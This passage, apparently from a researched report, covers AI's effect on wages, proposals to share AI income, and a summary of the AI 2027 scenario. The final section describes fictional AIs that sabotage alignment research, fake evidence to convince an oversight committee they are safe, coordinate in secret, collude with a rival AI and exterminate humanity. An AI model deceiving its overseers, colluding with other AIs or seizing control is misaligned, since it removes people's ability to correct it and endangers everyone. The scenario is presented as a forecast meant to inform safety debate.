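| Burst of automation | Many tasks very soon, while a long tail stays hard | Collapse, then recover as investment catches up |

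The scenarios are illustrations. Korinek and Suh took the 5 and 20 years from a guess that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023, and they define AGI more strictly than usual, as AI that can do every task humans can. The wage collapses occur because Korinek and Suh not only add machines but also let them take over tasks that only workers could do before. The earlier example, in which more capital raised wages even at an elasticity of 2, only added machines.

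A society could keep wages up by reserving some jobs for people, such as priests and judges. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and find that enough of them would keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. Slowing automation would also help workers, but society would give up a growing fraction of output. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, prefer to let automation continue and tax capital to fund a basic income. They find that both policies reduce growth but redistribution does more good.

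Bond and Kremens also calculate how fast automation has to be for capital owners to take nearly all income. In their model, machines take over a fixed percentage of the remaining human tasks each year. Labour keeps a stable share only if wages can grow fast enough:

required wage growth = automation rate ÷ (1 − elasticity)

At an elasticity of 0.5, the labour share falls towards zero if machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year and wages grow by less than 2% a year. If machines take over 5% each year, wages have to grow by 10% a year to prevent this. Capital owners could therefore end up with nearly all income even if the elasticity never rose above 1, a possibility that Albrecht overlooks. Bond and Kremens roughly estimated in 2024 that American automation was too slow for this to happen, but warned that it could speed up.

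### Labour's share and young workers in 2026

American workers received 53.0% of the output of businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the official series began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Over the year, hourly pay rose by 1.0% after inflation, more slowly than output per hour, which rose by 2.1%.

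AI may have contributed, but the labour share has been falling for decades. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) points to weaker unions and factories moving abroad. Imas mentions research that finds no fall when the share is measured consistently over time. Statisticians also revise the quarterly figures enough to affect claims about records. They put the first quarter of 2026 at 54.1% in May, as reported in Talking Points Memo's *U.S. Workers Are Getting Record-Low Compensation Based on Their Productivity*, but later cut it to 53.7%. They first put the second quarter at 52.9% and must have raised it since, or 53.0% would not be a record low.

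The best evidence that AI has affected jobs concerns young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied payroll records of millions of American workers up to June 2026. They compared occupations where AI can do much of the work with those where it can do little. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in the others. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and there was no sign of widespread job losses.

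Employment in exposed occupations can fall behind because other occupations are hiring faster, and some of the missing workers may have found jobs there, so the gap does not mean that AI destroyed 19% of young people's jobs. The timing also allows for other causes. According to a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, other researchers have found similar effects on hiring in the United States and Britain beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out only in November of that year, and the Federal Reserve had begun raising interest rates in March, which may have hurt hiring in some of the same occupations. But the gap has widened steadily since Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported it in August 2025, which is harder to explain by events in 2022.

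In the June interview, Imas saw little evidence of mass job losses, citing work by the Budget Lab at Yale. He said hiring of junior software developers was somewhat below its earlier trend, while demand for senior developers had, if anything, increased. His employer sells AI, but his view is consistent with Brynjolfsson and colleagues' finding that experienced workers have so far escaped job losses.

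None of this tests Trammell and Patel's forecast, which depends on what happens when machines can operate without any workers. More informative evidence would be capital's share of income rising for years as firms added machines, or wages falling in occupations where machines had taken over most of the tasks. Data on how much extra people will pay for human service when a machine provides the same thing for less would also help, but Imas says that economists have hardly any, and that nobody properly tracks which jobs AI is creating and destroying.

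## Proposals to share AI income, from windfall pledges to public funds

If owners of capital receive most of the economy's income, people who own very little will need some other claim on it. On April 6, 2026, OpenAI published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a policy paper on how the United States should prepare for superintelligence. Its main idea for sharing income was a public wealth fund, a publicly owned portfolio of assets whose returns go to citizens or to public services. On the page introducing the paper, OpenAI calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

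### OpenAI's public wealth fund

The fund would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth, including people who have never bought a share. According to the passage quoted in Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, it could hold long-term investments in both AI companies and firms that adopt AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens. Owning both is sensible because competition may push down developers' profits and leave most of the gains with the firms that use their models.

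OpenAI leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out together where the fund's first assets would come from. Their choice would affect how much the fund could pay out and who would bear the cost. Suppose the fund holds $1 trillion of shares that return 7% a year. If companies handed over the shares, at existing shareholders' expense, the fund could pay out $70 billion a year, or about $206 to each of 340 million Americans. If the government borrowed the trillion at 4% to buy the shares, interest would take $40 billion a year, leaving about $88 for each American, and taxpayers would bear the risk that the shares return less than the interest. OpenAI's description also omits how big the fund would be, who would run it and whether it would vote its shares.

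OpenAI is only a little more definite about taxes. According to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, the company wants the richest investors to pay more tax on capital gains, businesses to pay tax on lasting profits from AI, and some kind of tax on work that machines take over. One aim is to keep funding programmes such as Social Security, which depend on payroll taxes that shrink when wages do. American payroll taxes take roughly 15% of most wages. In an economy that earns 100 and pays 60 in wages, they would raise 9. If wages fell to 20 and capital income doubled from 40 to 80, they would raise only 3. An extra 7.5% tax on capital income would make up the missing 6.

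A higher rate on capital gains would miss much of that income, however. American law taxes a gain only when the owner sells, and heirs owe nothing on growth from before they inherited. A founder can live on loans against shares and never pay tax on their growth. Taxing profits from AI is also difficult, because someone has to decide how much of a company's profit came from AI. A bank that cuts its costs with AI, for example, would have an incentive to understate that share.

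Other proposals are for people who still have jobs or have just lost them. OpenAI suggests trials of a four-day week at full pay. It also wants unemployment benefits, cash aid and training vouchers to expand automatically when measures of disruption pass set thresholds. Automatic expansion could get help to people faster than a new law, but only if lawmakers pick the right measures. A threshold based on total unemployment would have missed the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among young workers.

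### How critics judged OpenAI's motive

OpenAI admits in the paper that the gains could concentrate in a few firms "like OpenAI". *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) collected reactions from policy specialists. Lucia Velasco, an economist who formerly led AI policy at a United Nations office, called OpenAI "the most interested party" in the debate but thought its paper deserved to be taken seriously, because most governments still treat AI as a technology problem rather than an economic one. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, said she had heard all of it in Senate meetings in 2023 and 2024, and that any real mechanism was missing then and still is.

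Others were harsher. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". He meant that reforms this large will not happen on their own, so talking about them can be a way to avoid regulation. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, noted that the paper came out as competition was rising and with a stock market listing ahead.

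Political spending by OpenAI's executives is better evidence of motive than the company's publications. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, thought the paper improved on OpenAI's earlier ones. But he noted that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political group that has campaigned against Alex Bores, the main sponsor of New York's AI safety law. Calvin has his own dispute with OpenAI, which he accuses of trying to intimidate his organisation. Still, OpenAI could answer the criticism fairly easily by lobbying for the taxes in its paper as hard as the industry lobbies against regulation. Leicht made a similar suggestion.

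Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may also want a public fund as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. If every voter received a cheque from OpenAI's profits, the government would have a reason to rescue the company in a crisis and to treat it leniently the rest of the time. This would be true even if OpenAI's motives were pure. Spreading the fund's money across the whole economy, as OpenAI suggests, would weaken the effect but not remove it.

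### Altman's American Equity Fund

Sam Altman had proposed a much more exact plan, the American Equity Fund, five years earlier in *Moore's Law for Everything* (Altman, 2021). Companies above a certain size would pay the fund 2.5% of their market value each year in shares, and owners of private land would pay it 2.5% of their land's value in dollars. Every adult citizen would receive a yearly distribution of dollars and shares. Altman projected that after a decade this would be worth about $13,500 a year to each of 250 million adults.

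He started with American companies worth about $50 trillion and private land worth about $30 trillion, and assumed that both would roughly double.

Companies: $100 trillion × 2.5% = $2.5 trillion

Land: $60 trillion × 2.5% = $1.5 trillion

Per adult: $4 trillion ÷ 250 million = $16,000

Altman's figure is lower because he expected the taxes to reduce the value of the companies and land being taxed. The projection doesn't depend on extraordinary profits from AI, since company values had doubled in a typical decade without them. The payment is large because the fund taxes nearly all big companies and all private land, rather than a handful of AI developers. Payments of $13,500 each would cost about $3.4 trillion a year, roughly two-thirds of federal revenue in 2025.

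Because the tax is paid in shares, even companies without profits can pay it. At its November 2026 valuation, OpenAI would owe $31 billion a year, about three times its third-quarter revenue. It could not pay that in cash, but it could issue new shares. If the public kept all the shares it received, it would own 22% of each company after ten years (1 − 0.975¹⁰) and half after about 27 years.

Altman wanted to phase the tax in, reaching 2.5% only when GDP had grown by 50%. That would take about 20 years at 2% growth and a little over four at 10%, so the full tax would come soon only if AI made the economy grow very fast. It would then take more than a third of a 7% annual return. Albrecht's objection to capital taxes therefore applies to the part that falls on companies, because savers might invest less, but not to the land tax, because taxing land doesn't reduce its supply.

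The 2026 paper keeps the idea of a fund but drops the projected payment and the taxes on company value and land. Altman may have concluded that a vaguer plan would win more support, but the new plan also doesn't commit his company to anything.

### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies, without waiting for Congress, sign binding contracts promising to give away part of their profits if these ever become enormous. The amount depends on profits as a share of world output, so inflation and ordinary economic growth would not trigger payments. As with income tax, each suggested rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket.

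| Profit as a share of world output | Rate on profit in this bracket |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Assume that world output is $125 trillion a year. The first bracket then ends at $125 billion and the second at $1.25 trillion. A firm that earned $1 trillion would owe:

1% × ($1,000 billion − $125 billion) = $8.75 billion

That is less than 1% of its profit, or about $1 for each of the world's 8.2 billion people. A firm that earned $5 trillion would owe 1% of $1,125 billion plus 20% of $3,750 billion, which is $761 billion, or about $93 per person. The clause would therefore collect a substantial share of a company's profit if that profit reached several percent of the world economy, but almost none of it if the company were merely the most profitable in history.

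O'Keefe and colleagues wanted the promise to be cheap for companies that sign early. They calculated that signing would cost a hypothetical firm with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060 about $650 million in present value (2010 dollars). That is about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. But the cost rises in proportion to the chance of success, reaching $13 billion at a 20% chance, so companies become less willing to sign as huge profits become more likely.

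As of December 2026, no AI company is publicly known to have signed a Windfall Clause. The nearest equivalent was OpenAI's profit cap, which from 2019 limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to OpenAI's nonprofit. OpenAI removed the cap in its October 2025 restructuring and gave the nonprofit shares instead.

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxes might be better overall. They favour the Windfall Clause because it needs the consent of one company rather than a political majority, and the money can go to other countries. But they worry that companies would use accounting tricks to avoid paying. Yelizarova, a founding researcher of the Windfall Trust, which works on sharing the gains from AI worldwide, argues in *The Missing Institution* that this is a serious weakness, since firms can hide, shift or reinvest their profits. She thinks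 shares would be harder to evade because they give a legal claim on a company's future value.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced a plan to put 5% of its stock into a public benefit fund, if shareholders approve, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). Its board could add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline that Anthropic had yet to announce. At the November offer price, 5% would be worth $75 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its money when it announced the plan. The fund might give to charities or pay particular groups of people directly, and Anthropic's appointees would decide how the public benefits.

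### Sanders's bill for a half share

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on June 18, 2026, would take far more from the companies. The American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Large companies with other businesses would have to split off their AI operations, so that the public received half of the AI business. Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would start with $7 trillion and could pay everyone in the country more than $1,000 a year.

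$7 trillion × 5% ÷ 340 million ≈ $1,029

Existing shareholders, including people with pensions, would pay for this. The fund's assets come to about $20,600 per American. A person who owned $41,200 of shares in these companies would lose $20,600 of them and gain a stake in the fund worth the same amount. Anyone who owned less would gain overall, at least if the tax did not depress share prices. That includes most Americans, because share ownership is concentrated.

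Sanders's office says the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if AI shares fell. The government would lose no money of its own because it would not have bought the shares, but the payments would shrink. If share prices halved, the $1,029 payment would fall to about $515.

The bill would change control as well as income. A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and could try to block decisions it considered harmful. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Voters would gain influence they now lack, but only indirectly, through politicians who may want things from AI companies that the public does not. Anthropic's recent dispute with the Department of Defense is an example of what officials can ask for.

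Paying dividends could also reduce the commission's voting power. Many AI companies pay little or nothing to shareholders, so the fund would have to sell shares to raise the money. If it sold 5% of its holding each year, its stake would fall from 50% to about 30% in ten years. The commission would have to choose between paying citizens more now and keeping more say over AI later.

*AI Dividends Without Taxing Compute, Automation, or Equity* (Vincent, 2026) lists critics including the Washington Post's editorial board and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Economists worry that a tax on AI could slow investment and growth. A truly one-time tax should slow them less, because it falls on companies that already exist. But investors who have lost half their shares may not believe it will be the last.

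Still, 69% of Americans in one survey supported making AI companies put half their stock into a public fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). Vice President JD Vance has said that President Trump also supports giving Americans a stake but prefers "pre-distribution", or sharing ownership early, to cash (Tom's Hardware, *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50 percent public ownership*). Congress had not passed Sanders's bill by December 2026. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, although he could reintroduce it.

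### The size of the payments

The same sum works for any scheme that pays people from company profits:

payment per person = public stake × profits distributed ÷ number of people

| Public stake | Profits distributed each year | Per American (340 million) | Per person worldwide (8.2 billion) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | $1 trillion | $147 | $6 |
| 50% | $1 trillion | $1,471 | $61 |
| 5% | $20 trillion | $2,941 | $122 |
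| 20% | $20 trillion | $11,765 | $488 |

A 5% stake in firms that distribute $1 trillion a year would pay each American enough for a week or two of groceries. A 20% stake in firms that distribute $20 trillion would pay a family of four about $47,000, well above the official poverty line. Either could be called a "public wealth fund". The stake in the second row pays half as much as the one in the third, although it is ten times as large.

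Profits of twenty trillion dollars would equal two-thirds of today's American GDP, so they would require machines to have taken over a great deal of work. As long as AI companies are losing money, even a big stake pays very little unless the fund sells its shares. By the time profits are large enough to support people, shares will cost far more and their owners will have more money to fight a tax. This favours taking a stake early, as Sanders and Anthropic both propose, though in very different amounts.

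Elon Musk's answer to Anthropic shows that the form of a gift matters little when the gift is small. He recommended giving shares "directly to the public" and promised one SpaceX share to every American child in 2027. The National puts the total at about $10.7 billion, for about 73 million children. Each child would own capital directly, with no official in between, but it would be worth only about $146.

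### How much control each scheme gives citizens

Schemes to share AI income differ in size, which determines how much people are paid, and in form, which determines how much say they get over the machines that generate the income. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) rank proposals from least to most by how much control over capital each would give citizens.

| Scheme | What citizens control | Nearest proposals |
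| --- | --- | --- |
| Philanthropy | Nothing; owners choose what to give and to whom | Anthropic's fund and its founders' pledges |
| Universal basic income | Their votes for the politicians who tax and regulate companies | Cash payments from taxes like those in OpenAI's paper |
| Public fund | The same votes, plus the state's powers as a shareholder | OpenAI's fund; Sanders's bill |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own, perhaps with voting rights | The share payments in Altman's 2021 plan; Musk's gift |
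| Basic capital with a power to switch machines off | Physical control of particular machines | None; an illustration |

Under the Windfall Clause, a contract would oblige the company to pay, whereas ordinary philanthropy is voluntary. The recipients would still have no say in how the company built or used AI.

Trammell and Ho warn that control has more than one dimension, so the order is not strict. A public fund that votes as one large shareholder may influence a company more than millions of people with a few shares each. Sanders's commission could block a decision in one meeting if it had the votes, while small shareholders would first have to find each other and agree. Founders with special shares could outvote either group. On most matters, for example, Anthropic's founders could outvote a fund that held half of the company's ordinary stock.

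Ownership is also more secure than a basic income if a company moves abroad, because shareholders can still collect dividends and vote even if the government loses the power to tax the company.

Trammell and Ho suggest three reasons for the state to invest on citizens' behalf, rather than leave those who want this security to buy shares with a basic income. People might save too little because they are used to supporting themselves by working. Each person who owns shares also helps protect others, by making it harder for a few owners to dominate everyone. And a large fund can buy into private companies that small savers cannot.

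Russia's privatisation in the 1990s shows the risk of simply handing out capital. The government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many who needed cash sold them cheaply to brokers, which helped create the oligarchs. Yelizarova thinks Czechoslovakia did better because it explained its vouchers to the public, but many Czechs signed theirs over to investment funds, and some fund managers later looted the companies. A ban on selling would stop people from giving up their shares for too little, but it would also stop a parent from selling some to pay for an operation.

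The proposal in the last row of the table is meant to replace the strike for people who live on dividends, since they cannot stop production by staying at home as workers can. Trammell and Ho imagine giving each citizen a piece of valuable equipment with a device that lets the owner direct it, shut it down or destroy it. They admit that this sounds cartoonish and could be dangerous, since hackers or a hostile state might use the same devices to disable a power grid. Owners who switched off their machines would also lose the income from them, as strikers lose wages, so the threat would work only if many owners acted together.

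How much this control matters depends on whether payments would last without it. Trammell and Ho point out that rich countries already support the old and the disabled, whose work earns little. But most voters in those countries still work and expect to be old one day.

### Payments outside the United States

Most of these schemes would pay only Americans. OpenAI's fund is for "every citizen", Altman's was for adult citizens, and Sanders's dividend would go to people in America. OpenAI says the solutions "must ultimately be global" and proposes an international network of AI institutes to share safety information, but it does not propose an international wealth fund.

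This is especially awkward for Sanders, who argues that the public deserves half of the AI companies because AI draws on "the collective knowledge of humanity". The training data also includes writing by Nigerians and Indonesians, so his argument supports a worldwide dividend at least as well as an American one. Vincent also bases his plan on the use of public data. He finds a single global fund morally attractive but thinks national or regional funds are more realistic, with treaties setting aside some of the money for the rest of the world.

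The Windfall Trust is working on the global version. Yelizarova describes a fund that would hold AI wealth for everyone, pay the poorest communities first, and expand as the money grew. She suggests the money could come from shares in AI companies and their suppliers, a levy on firms that replace much of their workforce with AI, and national taxes that governments agree to pass on. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, has been researching the trust's legal and financial design. As of December 2026, no company or government was publicly known to have committed money to the dividend.

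Paying the poorest first makes a small fund far more useful. Split among everyone in the world, $50 billion is about $6 each. Split among the roughly 800 million people who live on less than about $3 a day, it is about $62 each, or several weeks' income for many of them. But the poorest people have the least power to insist on being paid. Alaskans can vote against politicians who cut their oil dividend, typically $1,000 to $2,000 a year, and the state has still cut it when money was short. A villager in Malawi who depended on payments from the US government or a San Francisco AI company could not vote against the people who cut them.

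Some governments may prefer to start their own funds. In November 2026 Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said he agreed in principle with Sanders's idea and had told two ministries to study a Malaysian AI fund, according to Lowyat.NET's *PM: Govt Exploring AI Wealth Fund For Malaysians* (2026). His government had not said how it would pay for the fund or who would qualify. Malaysia has some leverage because companies want to build data centres there, and it already sets conditions for foreign investors. Google has promised to spend 600 million ringgit on water supply, about 1% of its $15 billion investment, and to train 1,000 people in AI, but Malaysia gets no shares. Malaysia could also buy shares in AI companies on the open market, but it would have to pay full price for what Sanders wants Americans to get free.

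## AI 2027: extinction in one ending, rule by a committee in the other

Schemes for sharing AI income assume that people will still control the companies and governments that are supposed to pay. In one ending of *AI 2027*, AIs take control and kill everyone. In the other, humans stay in control, but only ten to twenty of them have the final say.

Five people wrote the scenario for the AI Futures Project. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a RAND forecasting programme. Thomas Larsen had done AI safety research, Romeo Dean was a student at Harvard, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 readers.

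*AI 2027* is a forecast that its authors hope doesn't come true. They chose 2027 because they thought it the most likely year for AGI, although their median estimates were somewhat later. They compare writing the forecast to predicting how a third world war would go. Many of the details are therefore bound to be wrong, and the story is more useful as an account of how one event could lead to the next.

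### How power narrows before the endings split

AI 2027 centers on OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose rivals are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain uses its AIs mainly to speed up its own research, so each model helps build the next. By August 2027, American companies have 70% of the world's compute, including OpenBrain's 20%, and DeepCent, a fictional Chinese rival, has 10%.

A fifth of the world's compute is far from a monopoly. OpenBrain gets further ahead by keeping its best models to itself.

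| Model | Date in the scenario | Speed of OpenBrain's research on better methods | Who has access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent-1 | Early 2026 | 1.5 times normal | The public |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | 3 times | OpenBrain and a few dozen officials, until China steals it |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 4 times | OpenBrain; the public gets a weaker version in July |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | 50 times | OpenBrain; the public learns of it from a leak in October |

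OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to copy itself onto other servers and survive there. The company gives this danger as its reason for not releasing the model, but it also wants to concentrate on research. Apart from Chinese spies, only about 250 people know what Agent-2 can do. Kokotajlo and Lifland count 200 OpenBrain staff and 50 officials. Of the staff, 140 work on making the AI more capable and only 10 on alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend.

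All 50 officials work for the executive branch. OpenBrain keeps the White House informed because only the White House could stop the company in time. Congress and the courts are too slow, defer too much to the President and know too little. Britain's AI safety institute has a right to see models before deployment, but OpenBrain decides that using a model inside the company doesn't count as deployment. When the government requires security clearances, some employees who sympathise with AI safety lose their jobs because their bosses fear they will talk to the press.

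In October 2027 the New York Times publishes a leaked memo warning that Agent-4 seems to be sabotaging the research meant to keep it under control. Congress issues subpoenas, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while DeepCent is only two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in the ending where humanity goes extinct, and 6–4 to slow down, a change of two votes, in the ending where humanity survives.

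### The race ending

Agent-4 has learned the wrong goals because OpenBrain's training mostly rewarded success at hard tasks, and outside a few areas the company could not tell honest answers from ones that only looked honest. Agent-4 cares about doing research and gaining resources, and treats its instructions as a nuisance. After the committee votes to continue, OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but leave Agent-4's goals unchanged. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4.

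Agent-5 gains power mostly by being useful. It uses faked evidence, including a tool that supposedly reads its thoughts and shows they are harmless, to convince the committee that it is safe. By the end of 2027 it advises cabinet officials, generals and leading members of Congress. In 2028 it manages the loss of jobs so well that people are happy to be replaced. The armed forces let it make decisions without human approval because it has persuaded them that China is building terrifying weapons. People still hold the top jobs, but they nearly always follow its advice.

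China's AI could have restrained Agent-5, but it has bad goals of its own, and the two AIs prefer a bargain to a war. In 2029 the American and Chinese governments agree to replace both AIs with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to serve both countries but actually serves the AIs it replaced.

For a while almost everyone lives well. Most diseases have cures, poverty has ended, people without real work collect a luxurious basic income, and early investors are trillionaires. In mid-2030 the robot economy needs the land people still occupy, so Consensus-1 releases biological weapons that kill most people within hours, and drones hunt down the rest.

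No group of people keeps its gains, because every human claim on the wealth has to be enforced, whether by courts for a shareholder or an army for a president, and by 2029 the AIs effectively run both. The trillionaires' fortunes therefore protect them no better than a basic income protects everyone else. People also have almost nothing to trade, apart from odd jobs such as finding scrap equipment. Consensus-1 lets the payments continue only because waiting is safer than starting a fight it might lose.

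### The slowdown ending

If the committee votes to slow down, it first cuts off the shared memory that lets Agent-4's copies coordinate in secret. Researchers question the isolated copies, catch them telling contradictory lies, and shut Agent-4 down. They replace it with Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can read. Safer-1 speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4 by then, so DeepCent catches up.

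To regain the lead, the President uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. He shuts down the AGI projects of the five American companies closest behind OpenBrain and has them sell OpenBrain most of their compute. OpenBrain's share of world compute rises from 20% to 50%, which is about 70% of US compute. The rivals' leaders agree because they get positions in the merged project.

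The enlarged Oversight Committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. It adopts four main rules:

- the full committee must approve any change to the Spec, the document that sets out the AIs' goals and rules;
- the committee's formal orders override those of any individual leader;
- the AIs must not help anyone change the goals of future AIs without approval;
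- all members, their staff and their AI assistants can read the logs of everyone's conversations with the AIs, except those of ordinary consumers.

The log rule stops committee members from secretly using a superhuman AI to plot against each other. If an executive asked an AI how to force out the President, the President's staff could read the question. The rule and the AIs' readable reasoning also make it harder to build AIs with a hidden loyalty to one person. But the rules protect members from each other much better than they protect the public from the committee, because no court, legislature or newspaper has a right to read the logs.

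Committee members support different candidates in the 2028 presidential election, but because of the log rule, none of them can get campaign advice from the AI without the others finding out. They agree to give both major parties equal access, partly on principle and partly because someone might expose them if they didn't. The Vice President is far behind in March but wins easily in November, after a peace deal with China.

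Equal access makes the election fairer, but not completely fair. In May the government releases a superhuman AI with secret instructions to improve public opinion of AI, which probably helps the Vice President, whose administration built it. Smaller parties get no comparable help. The Vice President's opponent wants Congress to control the AIs, but the Vice President says Congress would be too slow, and most voters accept this.

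By 2029 basic income and foreign aid have ended poverty, even in developing countries, but wealth inequality has soared. Scarce things such as Manhattan penthouses are further out of most people's reach, and even the richest tycoon ranks below the tiny group that controls the AIs.

That circle also controls what other people can find out. The AI adviser on everyone's phone tries to answer honestly "except on certain topics", and a superintelligent surveillance system mostly limits itself to real crime. In 2030 the Chinese government falls in a bloodless coup that the AIs have planned for years. Countries then join a world government that is called the United Nations but is obviously under American control, and most of the people living under it had no vote in the American election.

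### Whether the committee gives up its power

*AI 2027* considers it unlikely that a committee with this much power can coexist with democracy for long. Superhuman AI is cheap by then, so people can use it to investigate who really runs the country. Once they find out, they will demand that elected institutions take over. The committee then has to hand over its power or use the AIs to subvert democracy. *AI 2027* calls both outcomes plausible but doesn't assign a probability to either.

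Disagreement within the committee is the best hope for it giving up power. If some members plot to keep power, others can warn Congress or the press. A split committee couldn't direct the AIs against Congress, which could do little against a united committee that controlled them all. Members might also be reluctant to defend the undemocratic side in public. A larger group is more likely to include people who care about outsiders, so power that reaches Congress might spread further and eventually return to voters.

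The committee could keep its power for several reasons. Some members may have no moral objection to ruling, and they could outvote, expel or buy off those who do. Others may have committed crimes on their way up and fear what superintelligent investigators would find. Coups have usually been dangerous for the people attempting them, but the AI could offer the committee a nonviolent plan with very little risk of failure. It could even keep elections going while manipulating public opinion so that voters always choose what the committee wants.

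According to AI 2027, if the committee does keep power, it could probably hold on to it indefinitely, and the struggle would most likely be over in 2028 because the AI could already foresee the outcome. By the time the public started demanding a handover, the members would probably know whether it was going to happen. The log rule would help before then by making plots visible to other members, but only while enough of them objected and the plotters couldn't remove those who did.

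### Why the authors do not recommend this ending

*AI 2027* favors the vote to slow down but rejects many of the choices that follow. Its writers summarize the ending as humanity muddling through with luck, rude awakenings, hard technical work and "virtuous people winning power struggles". Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that they later recommended a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China instead.

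AI 2027 also calls the ending optimistic about alignment, because several difficult things go right in quick succession. The researchers catch Agent-4, although AI 2027 says it is very plausible that nobody would. Safer-1's written reasoning accurately reflects what it is doing. By January 2028, after about a month of experiments on Safer-1, the team has an AI with the right goals. Each AI then checks its more capable successor, and eventually people can no longer follow the work themselves.

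A mistake early in that chain could affect every later model. By April 2028, AIs have written most of the tests and arguments that are supposed to show the newest model is safe. If the team made such a mistake, this ending could turn into the other one, with the committee deceived as the officials are there. The committee's power is therefore not the only risk, because that power depends on AIs that may not be obeying it.

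### Whether it could happen this fast

FutureSearch (2025) criticized the scenario's timetable, though it had co-authored the forecast of when AI would outperform the best human programmers. It expected that milestone to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did. It also cited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who said in October 2025 that the bottleneck was "actually making it work".

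In *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, one reader on the forum LessWrong accepts most of the story up to the end of 2026 but not Agent-2, the model that triples the speed of research. Earlier models are tools that make human researchers faster. From Agent-2 onwards, AI does much of the research that produces better AI, and past trends are a poor guide to how fast that would go. *AI 2027* also says that its forecast is much less grounded after 2026, and that the path from AI engineer to superhuman AI could be up to five times faster or slower.

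In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their predictions for 2025 and found that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as they had forecast (AI Futures Project, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026).

| Prediction for 2025 | Forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best score on a test of fixing real software bugs, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
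| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The overall grade in AI 2027's self-assessment depends on the averaging method. A simple average of all the predictions gives 75%, but almost half of them concern compute. The preferred method averages by category, which gives compute less weight and lowers the grade. The self-assessment is more credible for using the less flattering method, but it tests only the easiest part of the forecast. It provides almost no evidence about how a misaligned AI or a frightened president would behave.

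At 65% of the forecast pace, the jump from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expected growth in compute and research staff to slow, so they moved this period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then made their timelines slightly shorter again.

A slower pace would affect who controls AI as well as when the scenario's events happen. Congress and the courts are powerless in the story mainly because events move so fast. In reality, a federal court ruled for Anthropic against the Department of Defense within months of the start of their dispute. OpenBrain goes from Agent-3 to Agent-4 in the same number of months, so a court that works well today could still be too late at the scenario's speed.

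### How far ahead the leading company is

OpenBrain's lead of three to nine months looks too large so far. The AI Futures Project put the real gap between the top American companies at zero to two months in early 2026. One reader replied that no company was still clearly ahead, because each was best at different things.

Other measures from 2026 support this. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses ratings based on people's votes between pairs of AI answers. In March, Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. On the usual formula for such ratings, the 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means that people would prefer Anthropic's answer only slightly more than half the time:

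1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−22/400)) ≈ 53%

First place on Epoch AI's capabilities index has also changed hands repeatedly, and OpenAI used only about 9% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

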